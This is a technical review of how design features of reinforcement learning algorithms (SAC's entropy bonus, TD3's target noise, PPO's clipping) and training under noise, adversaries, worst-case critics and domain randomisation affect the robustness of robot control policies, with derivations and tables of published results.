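Training settings also affect how much reward noise hurts performance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random reward flips, depending on the model, when training without clipping and with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. None of these experiments compares PPO and GRPO on the same base model with the same errors, so they don't show whether either algorithm tolerates noise better.

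The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

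## Do the algorithms' own design features make policies robust?

SAC gives its policy an entropy bonus for keeping its actions random, TD3 adds noise to the target actions in its critic's updates, and PPO clips each update. Researchers often credit these features with making policies robust without extra effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), for example, states that TD3's target noise improves robustness because the critic learns values over a neighbourhood of actions. The argument for SAC's entropy bonus is the most developed, and it starts with altered rewards.

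### Why an entropy bonus guards against altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that a policy's return plus its entropy bonus equals its worst return over a certain set of other reward functions. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1.

Suppose an adversary sees the policy π and then lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ raises it. Let u(a) be the probability of a under uniformly random choice, here ½, and α the temperature. The adversary must obey

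Σ u(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

so it can lower one reward only by raising the other. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives

0 ≥ log Σ π(a) [u(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) / π(a)] ≥ Σ π(a) [Δ(a)/α − log(π(a)/u(a))]

The policy's average loss, Σ π(a)Δ(a), is therefore at most αD, where D = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/u(a)) measures how far the policy is from uniform choice. The adversary reaches this limit with Δ(a) = α log(π(a)/u(a)), so the worst-case reward is the ordinary reward minus αD. Since D is a constant minus the entropy, the policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy also has the highest worst-case reward.

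The derivation follows *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022), which extends it to many steps and to other *regularisers*, terms that reward or penalise the shape of the policy itself. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) had already shown that the link also holds for regularisers other than entropy.

The table applies the formula to the two actions. The last column shows the guarantee for a policy that always takes the better action and so earns 2 points when nobody alters the rewards.

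| Temperature α | Chance of better action | Ordinary reward | Guaranteed reward | Guarantee if always taking the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.55 | 1.52 | −1.47 |

At α = 1, the random policy earns 0.27 points less ordinary reward than the policy that always takes the better action, but its guarantee is 0.31 points higher. At α = 0.1, both differences are almost zero.

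Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy itself instead of D, and this substitution adds α log 2 to the guarantee. At α = 1, the guaranteed reward becomes 2.31, which is more than the reward for either action. The reward used in training therefore can't belong to the protected set. A higher temperature also shrinks the set in this version, which Eysenbach and Levine call somewhat surprising. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute both oddities to the added constant. With D, the set contains the training reward and grows with the temperature.

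Either way, the set is a poor match for the most dangerous reward errors. In the version with D, the adversary cannot lower the reward of every action in a state, whatever the temperature, because the average of exp(Δ/α) would then exceed 1. With the walker's faulty speed sensor, the intended reward is 5 points below the received one for every action whenever the torso leans too far, so the entropy bonus gives no guarantee against this error.

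Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward theorem on four simulated robots with α = 0.2 and five seeds. SAC scored well under the worst-case reward, r − log π(a | s), and an algorithm without the entropy bonus did not. But that reward, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the ordinary return plus the entropy. The test therefore gives higher scores for randomness, which SAC trains for, so the result confirms the algebra but does not show that the robots behaved better.

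To protect a policy against a particular list of reward functions, designers must first find a training reward whose protected set covers the list. Eysenbach and Levine tried this on ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. Their method reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Training on the lowest listed reward for each action reached 56%, and choosing at random reached 60%.

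### Altered physics needs a different reward

Weak or noisy motors change what happens after a command, so they call for the second theorem, which concerns physics. It requires the learner to train on a *pessimistic reward*:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H[s′ | s, a]

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, r must be positive, and H[s′ | s, a] is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm penalises occasional low rewards heavily. A gait that earns 4 points at every step has an average log reward of 1.39. A gait that alternates between 9 points and 0.1 has a higher average reward, 4.55, but an average log reward of −0.05.

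The proof turns a change in physics into a change in reward. An average over altered physics p̃ equals an average over the training physics p in which each episode has a weight, the product of p̃/p over its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of terms log p̃ − log p, one per step, which act like changes to the reward. The argument for altered rewards then applies. For every p̃ in the protected set, the return plus entropy is at least

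T exp(J)

where J is the total of r̄ plus the policy's entropy over an episode under the training physics.

The guarantee applies to r, but the policy has to train on r̄. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Running SAC on r as usual gives a guarantee for a different reward, the one whose pessimistic version is r. If the physics is equally random everywhere and episodes last 1,000 steps, that reward is proportional to exp(1000r), so a step worth 4.01 points counts about 22,000 times as much as a step worth 4.

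The theorem also implies a very high temperature. It fixes α at 1 but divides the log reward by T, which for 1,000 steps is equivalent to using the undivided log reward with α = 1,000. One action would then be twice as probable as another only if it made the episode's sum of log rewards 693 higher. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only when the entropy coefficient, another name for the temperature, is relatively large.

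The adversary can change the physics by up to ε, averaged over the steps that the policy takes, so it can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy is protected against a larger set of changes.

Robot torques are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. Haarnoja and colleagues set SAC's default target at −1 per joint, or −6 per step for the walker, equivalent to a bell curve with a standard deviation of only about 0.09 on each joint. Over 1,000 steps, the lower bound on ε would be −6,000, which would not guarantee any robustness. The walker's simulator is also deterministic, which violates the theorem's assumption that the next state has finite entropy.

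In one worked example of the protected set, a one-dimensional system has random noise of standard deviation 1. The adversary may shift the next state by β if it also raises the noise to √2, provided that ½β² + 5.65 ≤ ε. Eysenbach and Levine note that the required budget is infinite if the noise stays at its original size. The example therefore does not cover a motor that always pushes slightly too hard, because such a motor shifts the state without adding noise.

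*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that regularising the policy alone protects only against uncertain rewards. For a ball-shaped set of possible transition dynamics, the equivalent penalty also depends on the size of the value function, and SAC's entropy bonus has no such term.

Adding the term takes little computation. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with both penalties, compared with 54.8 seconds with direct worst-case optimisation. However, the proof covers only small changes. With γ = 0.99 and 100 states, the radius of the ball can be at most about 0.001.

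### What happened when researchers varied the entropy bonus

The entropy bonus may or may not help in practice when the theorems don't cover a robot. Eysenbach and Levine tested its effect by training policies with and without a substantial bonus and then changing the task.

| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a goal | New obstacle made of three blocks, each 3 cm wide | With the bonus, the puck often went around it; without, it almost always hit it |
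| Push a puck to a goal | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the larger displacements |
| Press a button | Button appears nearer or farther away | The policy with the bonus was more robust |
| Insert a peg | Hole moved to the worst position found | Both succeeded nearly always for small shifts, only the policy with the bonus at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither beyond that |

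The main text names TD3 as the baseline for the obstacle and button tasks, but according to the appendix, both policies in each comparison came from the same SAC code. The entropy coefficients were 0.01 and 0.00001 for the obstacle, and 10 and practically zero for the button. This is a better experiment than a comparison with TD3 because only the entropy bonus varies, and it is good evidence that the bonus can help.

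In another test, Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots. Over five seeds, SAC with a large coefficient did at least about as well as Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's two adversarial methods. Those methods build on DDPG, an older algorithm, so the difference in base algorithm could have explained SAC's results. Larger networks, twin critics or more exploration did not significantly improve the adversarial methods, except that larger networks made one of them the best method on Hopper at high masses.

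None of these experiments added noise to the commands or weakened a motor. Displacing a puck resembles a single push, whereas a weak knee motor affects the robot's movement for the whole episode.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also isolated the effect of the entropy bonus, this time in PPO. They used only one algorithm because comparisons between algorithms are so uncertain, and trained ten policies at each of five entropy temperatures to control chaotic systems. Policies trained with the bonus were more robust to noisy observations. *ARCUS-H*, by contrast, claims that entropy makes SAC fragile to sensor noise.

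Explicit protection against disturbances can make SAC more robust, however much its entropy bonus already helps. Cui and colleagues added such protection in DR-SAC, which earned up to 9.8 times as much reward as ordinary SAC under common disturbances.

### Training with randomness, then switching it off

SAC trains a stochastic policy, but researchers usually evaluate it using its mean action. The reward theorem assumes that every action has a positive probability, so its guarantee no longer applies when the policy always takes the mean action. In the two-action table at α = 1, always taking the better action raises the ordinary reward from 1.73 to 2 but lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.62 to 1.31. With continuous actions, D is infinite for a deterministic policy, so no guarantee remains.

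The switch also removes the variety of routes that helped in the obstacle experiment. Suppose two routes lead to a goal and a new obstacle blocks one of them. A policy that picks a route at random succeeds half the time whichever route the obstacle blocks, while a deterministic policy always succeeds or always fails, depending on which route is blocked. If the obstacle is equally likely to block either route, both policies succeed half the time on average, so randomness improves only the worst case.

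Adding noise to a deterministic policy is no substitute for learning where to act randomly. In a navigation task with costly regions, SAC learned to act precisely near them and more randomly elsewhere. Both SAC and an ordinary policy with added Gaussian noise got around a new obstacle, but the noisy policy strayed into the costly regions.

Some of the benefit may survive the switch, because the entropy bonus also affects where the policy goes. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies the policy's most probable action, which for a bell curve is the mean. If a robot must never enter certain states, such as those beyond a cliff edge, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most log n in a state with n safe actions. When being beside the cliff reduces the number of safe actions from four to three, this limit falls from 1.39 to 1.10. Each step there can therefore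 reduce the bonus by up to 0.29α, so the policy learns to keep its distance.

In Massiani and colleagues' grid world, a higher temperature moved the most probable path away from the cliff but made the trip longer. They report from experiments, without a proof, that such policies stayed safe under stronger action noise than in training. They do prove that a sufficiently large finite penalty for failure leads to the same most probable actions as forbidding failure, so ordinary SAC could in principle learn this behaviour.

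The benefit disappears when the task has no cliff. In the one-number system with a penalty of x² and no limit on the force, the best command is −1.2x, which brings x to zero in one step. The entropy bonus spreads the commands around −1.2x, but their mean stays there because equal errors in either direction add the same penalty. Running the mean action therefore gives the same policy as training without the bonus.

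SAC policies that run on their mean action can be fragile. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested SAC this way on seven simulated tasks and found that Gaussian noise on the observations reduced its average return to 30% of the noise-free level. They did not include a version without the entropy bonus in this test, so it is unclear whether the bonus made the loss smaller or larger. Testing the same networks with both sampled and mean actions, at the same noise levels, would separate the effect of training from the effect of switching to mean actions.

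### TD3's target noise smooths the next action

TD3's critic target contains the average of Q(s′, a′ + η) over random noise η, instead of Q(s′, a′) itself. To see what the averaging does, suppose that Q has a ripple of the form sin(ωa) in one joint's torque a. Averaging over a bell curve with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple, and its curvature, by

exp(−σ²ω²/2)

TD3's target noise, with a σ of 0.2, shrinks a ripple that repeats every 0.5 units of torque to 4% of its height, but leaves one that repeats every 2 units at 82%. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes target noise as local averaging that reduces spiky curvature around the chosen action.

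This looks like what a policy needs, because the loss from small actuation noise is proportional to curvature. But the averaging applies to the *next* action. If the critic learned perfectly, it would satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′) + η)]

The current action a enters the equation through the reward and the next state, but the equation does not average over it, so Q(s, a) is the return from carrying out a exactly and then acting with noise at every later step. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so smoother targets probably also make its estimates smoother in the current action, but the equation does not guarantee this.

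Target noise encourages the policy to avoid risky places. A state beside a wall loses value if later noise can push the robot into the wall. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly compare target noise to SARSA, an older algorithm whose value estimates include the policy's own random actions. In a well-known exercise, SARSA learns to keep away from a cliff, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, learns to walk along the edge.

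TD3 uses noisy actions in its critic update, but its policy update still follows the gradient of Q at the exact current action. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses noisy actions in both updates. It derives them from one smoothed Bellman equation and describes TD3's version as a heuristic.

The critic must also estimate the value of noisy actions accurately. TD3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to actions during exploration but 0.2 to the actions used in the target, so the critic often evaluates actions farther from the policy's output than those the robot has recently tried.

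Nie and colleagues' results suggest that target noise gives limited protection. Their full-size random pushes of ±0.2 have the same standard deviation as TD3's usual target noise. Under these pushes, PPO, which has no target noise, kept about as much of its return as TD3 on Walker2D and more on Hopper. In the maze, TD3 still learned the path close to the wall. TD3 might have done worse without target noise, but the algorithms differ in too many other ways to determine that from this comparison.

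Fujimoto and colleagues removed only the target noise from TD3, but they measured the return without disturbance. There appears to be no published experiment that makes the same change and then runs the trained policies with noisy or weakened motors.

Averaging can also hide good actions, because it shrinks a narrow peak in Q whether the peak is an error or a real advantage. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) drops target noise from its version of TD3 because nearby actions can have very different values in the tasks it studies.

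### PPO's clipping stabilises training

Schulman and colleagues found, by removing clipping, that it helps keep training from collapsing. They changed only that feature, but they measured whether training succeeded on undisturbed robots, and stable training can still produce a fragile policy.

Nothing in the clipped objective favors robust policies. At the start of every update, the new and old policies are identical, so ρ = 1 for every recorded action. This value is inside the clipping range, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope. If that slope is zero, the policy doesn't change, with or without clipping. Clipping can still influence which policy training reaches, because it changes the steps taken during training.

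It also does not limit the total change. If each of 100 updates makes an action 20% more probable, its probability grows by a factor of about 83 million.

The firm and gentle policies in the one-number system can have the same return when there is no disturbance, so clipping gives no reason to prefer the firm one.

PPO's random sampling favours policies that are robust to actuation noise. Drawing a torque from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the same effect on the robot as commanding μ through a motor whose noise has standard deviation σ. The return that PPO maximises therefore reflects the effect of inexact actions, and policies that tolerate them score higher. SAC's sampling has a similar effect. How well this prepares a policy for real actuation noise depends on how much randomness remains late in training.

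Clipping may help more against corrupted rewards, because they do their damage during training. In one short language-model test, restoring clipping recovered some of the accuracy lost to random reward flips. This is again a benefit to training, and it does not show that the finished model tolerates disturbances better.

A direct test of clipping would be to train PPO with several clipping limits, choose policies with similar clean returns, and compare how well they perform when the motors are noisy or weakened. Matching the clean returns is essential because training without clipping often fails, and a walker that only stands still can keep most of its clean return under almost any fault.

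## Does training under disturbance make a policy robust?

If a policy will run on a robot with noisy motors, it seems sensible to train it with that noise. The simplest method is to add random noise to every command during training. Whether the policy then learns to cope with noise depends on which action the code stores with each reward.

### Storing the command or the executed action

Suppose the policy commands a, the noise adds ξ, and the motors carry out ã = a + ξ. A learner with a replay buffer, such as TD3, could store either action. If it stores the command, its critic learns

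Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a + ξ) + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

where the average E also runs over the noise. The noise has become part of the environment, and Q is the return to expect from sending command a to a noisy motor. If the learner stores the executed action, the critic learns

Q(s, ã) = r(s, ã) + γ E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

The noise no longer appears in the critic's update, because what happens next depends only on what the motors did, and the target is computed as if the motors will carry out the next command exactly. The critic therefore learns the noise-free value, apart from the effect of TD3's target noise, even though the robot went through the same noisy episodes.

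For example, a robot might press a fragile part into place. Its reward equals the force in newtons, but a force above 1 newton breaks the part and gives a reward of −10. Motor noise adds between −0.2 and 0.2 newtons to the commanded force, with every value equally likely. A learner that stores commands finds that the best command is 0.8, which earns 0.8 on average. A learner that stores executed forces correctly finds that the best force is 1.0, so it commands 1.0. With exact motors this second policy earns 1.0, but with noisy motors it breaks the part half the time and averages −4.55. The first policy avoids breaking the part under this noise, but earns 0.2 less than the second when the motors are exact.

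TD3 adds exploration noise to the policy's command and stores the sum, so more exploration noise does not train the critic to account for motor error. Actuation noise changes the action after the command is sent. Unless the robot measures what its motors did, the learner can store only the command, so the critic's value estimate for that command includes the effect of the noise.

### Exploration noise changes the clean return

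Exploration noise still affects the finished policy, because it determines what experience the policy learns from. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in 14,400 training runs. They trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and a deterministic version of SAC on six simulated tasks, with 20 seeds per setting. They compared Gaussian noise, which takes a fresh value at every step, with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts and so tends to push in the same direction for many steps. The table shows the best noise type and scale for each task, and how much of the variation in return scale explained.

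| Task | Best type | Best scale | Variation explained by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 1.7 | 26% |
| Pendulum swing-up | Gaussian | 0.5 | 12% |
| Reacher | Gaussian | 0.1 | 18% |
| Hopper | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 0.1 | 66% |
| Walker2D | Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | 0.1 | 61% |
| HalfCheetah | either | 0.5 | 15% |

These scales are the smallest, the largest and one middle value of the five that Hollenstein and colleagues tried, so the best scale for Hopper may be below 0.1. In Mountain-Car, a weak car needs large, persistent pushes to rock back and forth and climb out of a valley, but large noise topples Hopper. Reducing the noise during training worked better than constant noise on four of the six tasks and worse on one.

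All these are clean returns, measured without noise, so they don't measure robustness. They do complicate experiments on robustness, because training with noisy motors also makes the robot explore, which alone may raise or lower a policy's clean return. One way to separate the effects would be to train two TD3 policies with the same motor noise, one storing commands and the other storing executed actions. Both would explore with the same noise, but only the critic trained on commands would learn how noisy motors affect a command.

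### Training against an adversary

Random noise rarely hits a policy when it is most vulnerable, so Tessler and colleagues train the policy against an adversary that learns to find those moments. In one version, the adversary replaces the agent's action a with its own action b with probability p. In the other, it blends the two actions into (1 − m)a + mb. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return against the worst possible adversary.

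With takeover, the best achievable value of a state is

V(s) = (1 − p) max Q(s, a) + p min Q(s, b)

where the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b. The two choices stand in separate terms because the motors carry out only one of them. The agent can do no better than the action with the highest Q, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

When the agent's and adversary's actions are blended, the agent may gain by being unpredictable. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state task whose reward is a² for actions between −1 and 1. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and reduces the reward to (1 − 2m)², where m is the adversary's share of the blend. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the adversary can't tell which way to push, so its best choice is 0, which leaves (1 − m)². At m = 0.2, randomizing raises the guaranteed expected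 reward from 0.36 to 0.64.

Both versions also protect against some changes in the environment that involve no adversary. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer knows only that the physics belongs to a given set, and wants the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Takeover is a special case. An adversary that takes over with probability p changes the physics from P to (1 − p)P + pP_b, where P_b is the physics that would result if the robot always obeyed the adversary. The rewards change in the same way. By choosing p, the designer specifies a set of altered environments, one for each possible adversary.

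The set has limits, which are easiest to see for blending. The adversary can multiply a command by any factor from 1 − 2m to 1 by choosing b between −a and a. With m = 0.1, training covers motors that keep at least 80% of their strength. Covering a motor at half strength would require m = 0.25, and at m = 0.5 or above the adversary could cancel any command.

In principle, learning with an adversary need not take many more episodes than learning without one. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which an adversary sometimes takes over the agent's actions. Its algorithm plans the agent's actions from optimistic value estimates and the adversary's from pessimistic ones. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors,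 to come within a small ε of the best worst-case return, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs the same order. The result does not extend to neural networks or continuous torques.

### The training loop and its results

For robots, Tessler and colleagues extend DDPG with a second policy network that plays the adversary. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent and the adversary act together, by takeover or blending, and the learner adds exploration noise.
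2. The learner stores the executed action, the reward and the next state.
3. The critic trains on a target that includes the adversary's next move. For takeover, the target is r + γ[ (1 − p) Q(s′, π(s′)) + p Q(s′, b(s′)) ].
4. The agent's network changes its actions to raise Q. After one or more such updates, the adversary's network changes its actions to lower Q.

Storing the executed action would normally make the critic learn the value without disturbance. Here the critic's target includes the adversary's effect, so Q(s, a) is the return when a is executed exactly and the adversary acts from the next step onwards.

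Tessler and colleagues prove that an exact version of the takeover method converges for finitely many states, but the proof does not cover neural networks. Under blending, DDPG may also be unable to represent the best policy, because its policies are deterministic.

Takeover and blending were both tuned on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, and the policies were tested without an adversary on robots with unfamiliar masses. Takeover worked best with p between 0.1 and 0.15. Blending often did well, but small changes in its settings could alter the result drastically. For the other robots, p and m were kept at 0.1. On most of these robots, both methods beat ordinary DDPG, whether random actions replaced some of the policy's own or nothing disturbed the robot.

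On InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, takeover did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance. At p = 0.1, the adversary controls three steps in a row about once every 1,000 steps, and the agent can't recover a pole that has tipped too far.

The improvement without disturbance is surprising because ordinary DDPG trains for exactly that condition. Adversarial training cannot raise the best possible return without disturbance, so DDPG must have fallen short of it. One reason may be that DDPG explored too little. Policies trained with takeover and no exploration noise still outperformed DDPG with exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary alone made the robot try enough new actions.

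Another experiment kept the adversary in the critic's target but let the agent collect data alone. With blending, most of the improvement remained, so it came mainly from the changed target. With takeover, the improvement required the adversary in both the target and data collection, so exploration seems to matter in that case.

### A critic for the worst case

An adversary network has to learn from experience, which can take a lot of extra data. Nie and colleagues remove it and put the worst push straight into the critic's target. For a deterministic policy, the equation is

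Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ E[ min Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ) ]

where the minimum runs over all pushes δ of at most ε on each joint. In exact form, each application of this *worst-case Bellman operator* shrinks the largest error in Q_adv by at least the factor γ. The estimates therefore converge to the policy's value under the planning adversary. The program searches for δ with 15 to 20 small gradient steps, each of which lowers Q_adv and keeps the push within its limit.

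A policy trained only on the worst-case value, Q_adv, might become too cautious. Nie and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary critic and train the policy to maximise a weighted sum of both values, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. In the PPO version, the clipped objective includes both the worst-case value and the ordinary advantage.

With TD3, the two critics can pull the policy in opposing directions. Suppose the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the worst-case critic's is (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which does nothing for the clean return. When two gradients conflict like this, the program removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

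g − (g·h / |h|²) h

where g is the gradient to correct and h the other one. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), with an average of (0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction raises both values.

The table below compares this method with ordinary training and training under random noise, using at least ten seeds. Each cell gives the clean return, the retention under full-size random pushes, and the retention under the planning adversary.

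| Policy | Ordinary training | Random noise in training | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2964 / 63% / −4% | 2760 / 64% / 2% | 3135 / 63% / 17% |
| PPO, Walker2D | 4324 / 92% / 31% | 4366 / 96% / 21% | 4705 / 96% / 41% |
| PPO, Hopper | 3180 / 85% / 46% | 3108 / 86% / 57% | 3413 / 95% / 75% |
| TD3, Ant | 5548 / 84% / 13% | 5330 / 82% / 40% | 6228 / 84% / 46% |
| TD3, Walker2D | 3953 / 91% / 19% | 3830 / 100% / 28% | 4725 / 98% / 25% |
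| TD3, Hopper | 3155 / 68% / 20% | 2887 / 87% / 27% | 3618 / 88% / 25% |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9745 / 79% / 30% | 11167 / 79% / 26% | 12088 / 79% / 27% |

The worst-case critic gave the highest return in every test, but with TD3 it already had much of that lead without disturbance. Under both of these disturbances, retention after plain noise training was within six percentage points of the worst-case critic's on every robot. Against the one-step adversary, the worst-case critic had a clear advantage on two robots, retaining 79% on Ant and 71% on Hopper, compared with 62% and 40% after noise training.

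With PPO, by contrast, random noise in training hardly changed retention under random pushes, perhaps because PPO already samples its actions at random while it learns. The worst-case critic raised PPO's retention under the planning adversary on all three robots. Many of the returns in this comparison have standard errors of several hundred points, so small differences in retention are unreliable.

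The benefit is larger under stronger random pushes. Nie and colleagues trained TD3 with the worst-case critic at ε = 0.2 on Walker2D and tested it at ε = 0.4. The resulting policy kept 86% of its clean return under full-size random pushes, while ordinary TD3 kept 38%. The test did not include noise-trained policies, so it doesn't show whether training with plain noise would have worked as well. In the small maze where ordinary TD3 ran close to the wall, TD3 with the worst-case critic stayed farther from it.

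Most of the gain in TD3's clean return came from correcting conflicting gradients. Without this correction, the clean return was almost the same as ordinary TD3's on Ant, at 5,587, and slightly lower on Hopper. In PPO, the worst-case critic was also better than an ordinary critic in the same role. On Hopper, for example, the return under the planning adversary was 2,575 with the worst-case critic and 1,852 with the ordinary one.

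Searching for the worst push slows training. On Walker2D, the same number of steps took 5.4 hours with the worst-case critic and 1.9 hours with ordinary TD3. However, the worst-case method learned faster per step and needed 2.7 hours to match ordinary TD3's clean return.

### Preparing for the worst physics

The worst case can also concern the next state instead of the action. In DR-SAC, Cui and colleagues consider every distribution of next states that lies within a distance δ of the usual one. They measure distance by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the altered and the usual probabilities. The critic's target uses the lowest average value that any of these distributions can produce:

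max { −β log E[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ }

The maximum runs over a single number β ≥ 0, and V includes SAC's entropy bonus. The average E uses only the usual physics, so training doesn't require running the robot under altered physics.

Suppose a step usually leads to a state worth 10 points but has a 10% chance of leading to a fall worth 0. The ordinary average value is 9. With δ = 0.1, the worst allowed distribution raises the chance of a fall to about 26%, and that value drops to 7.4. An action that reliably leads to a state worth 8 then becomes the better choice.

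The recordings that DR-SAC learns from usually contain only one next state for each state and action. The formula needs several, so a generative network produces plausible alternatives. Another network supplies β for all states and actions, which avoids a separate calculation for each pair. Cui and colleagues report that this cut training time by more than 80% compared with RFQI.

A distribution within a finite KL divergence of the original can make a rare outcome more common, but it can't introduce an outcome that was impossible before. In a simulator without randomness, each action has exactly one outcome, so for any δ the set contains only the simulator's usual physics. Any protection must then come from the variety of next states that the generative network produces, which may or may not resemble the effect of a weak motor.

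### Why adversarial training succeeded in one study and failed in another

Nie and colleagues also retrained Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's adversarial methods with the recommended settings, and did not reproduce the improvement that the original experiments found. On Ant, the better of the takeover and blending methods had a clean return of 705, compared with 5,548 for TD3. On HalfCheetah, the better of the two had 1,461, compared with 9,745 for TD3.

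Retention would hide this failure, since on HalfCheetah it was 93% under full-size random pushes, well above TD3's 79%.

Tessler and colleagues compared their methods with DDPG, while Nie and colleagues compared the same methods with TD3, so the two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Training with an adversary could improve DDPG and still leave it far below TD3. This may have happened on Ant, where TD3 itself did badly without its twin critics. If the retrained methods kept DDPG's single critic, their return of 705 there may have little to do with the adversary.

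However, the base algorithm probably isn't the whole explanation. TD3 did slightly better on HalfCheetah without twin critics, so their absence can't account for a return of 1,461. Adding twin critics also didn't significantly help the adversarial methods in Eysenbach and Levine's tests.

Differences in tuning fit the pattern better. The recommended settings came from Hopper, where the retrained methods came closest to TD3 (2,865 points against 3,155). They fell further behind on Walker2D (2,616 against 3,953), and their scores collapsed on the other two robots. Nie and colleagues adjusted the push size and the critics' weights for each task in their own method but took the older methods' settings from the original paper, so a fair comparison would tune the older methods for each task too.

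An adversary that is too strong could also cause such a collapse. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained policies by blending in a weak adversary (m = 0.01) or a strong one (m = 0.2). The weak adversary left the clean return about the same, while the strong one lowered it significantly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Training with the strong adversary mostly improved performance on robots of altered mass, but they measured this as a ratio to each policy's own score at normal mass, and a lower clean return can raise that ratio by itself.

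They respond by adjusting m during training, according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. They write that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close, but their formula does the opposite, increasing m as the actions move closer together. They report that the method, built on SAC, did better than its baseline on robots with altered physics.

The effect of training length is harder to assess. An agent may need more steps when it trains against an adversary, because the problem is more difficult. When Tessler and colleagues updated the adversary more often than the agent, performance fell, but they note that the agent also received fewer updates in total. The older methods might therefore have improved on Ant and HalfCheetah with longer training, but Nie and colleagues did not report longer runs to test this.

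### Why noise helped so little on cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP on cart-pole with different amounts of white noise, for a million steps each, and tested every policy at a range of noise levels. Training with action noise brought no obvious improvement and, at some high levels, reduced the score dramatically. Training with observation noise reduced the score to almost zero. Training with noise applied to the pole helped slightly when the test noise was also strong, but lowered the score in milder conditions.

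Too little training does not seem to be the reason, at least for noise on the pole. When Glossop and colleagues extended PPO's training to 2 million steps, the noise-trained policies got worse and their small advantage under strong noise shrank. They suggest that the policy may fail to learn the cart-pole's behaviour and the noise at the same time. They did not repeat this check for action noise.

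Policies trained without action noise already coped well with it, which left little room for improvement. In the one-number system, noise does not change the best command, and a cart-pole near its upright position behaves similarly.

Noise could still help a learner find that command, because gentle corrections earn less reward under noise. But starting each episode from a different position has the same effect, and Glossop and colleagues already did this in all their training.

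Varying the physics worked much better. In *domain randomisation*, each training episode uses a different pole length, pole mass and cart mass. The next table shows PPO's root-mean-square error (lower is better) after training with increasingly wide ranges of these values.

| Test | No variation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
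| Noise on observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The medium and wide ranges include a pole and cart 1.5 times the normal size, so the improvement in the second row is expected. The taps are a better test of robustness, because none of these policies was trained with them. A policy that balances poles of many lengths can't rely on commands that suit only one length, and may learn to correct errors more firmly. Training on varied sizes did little harm to undisturbed performance, where the error rose only with the widest range.

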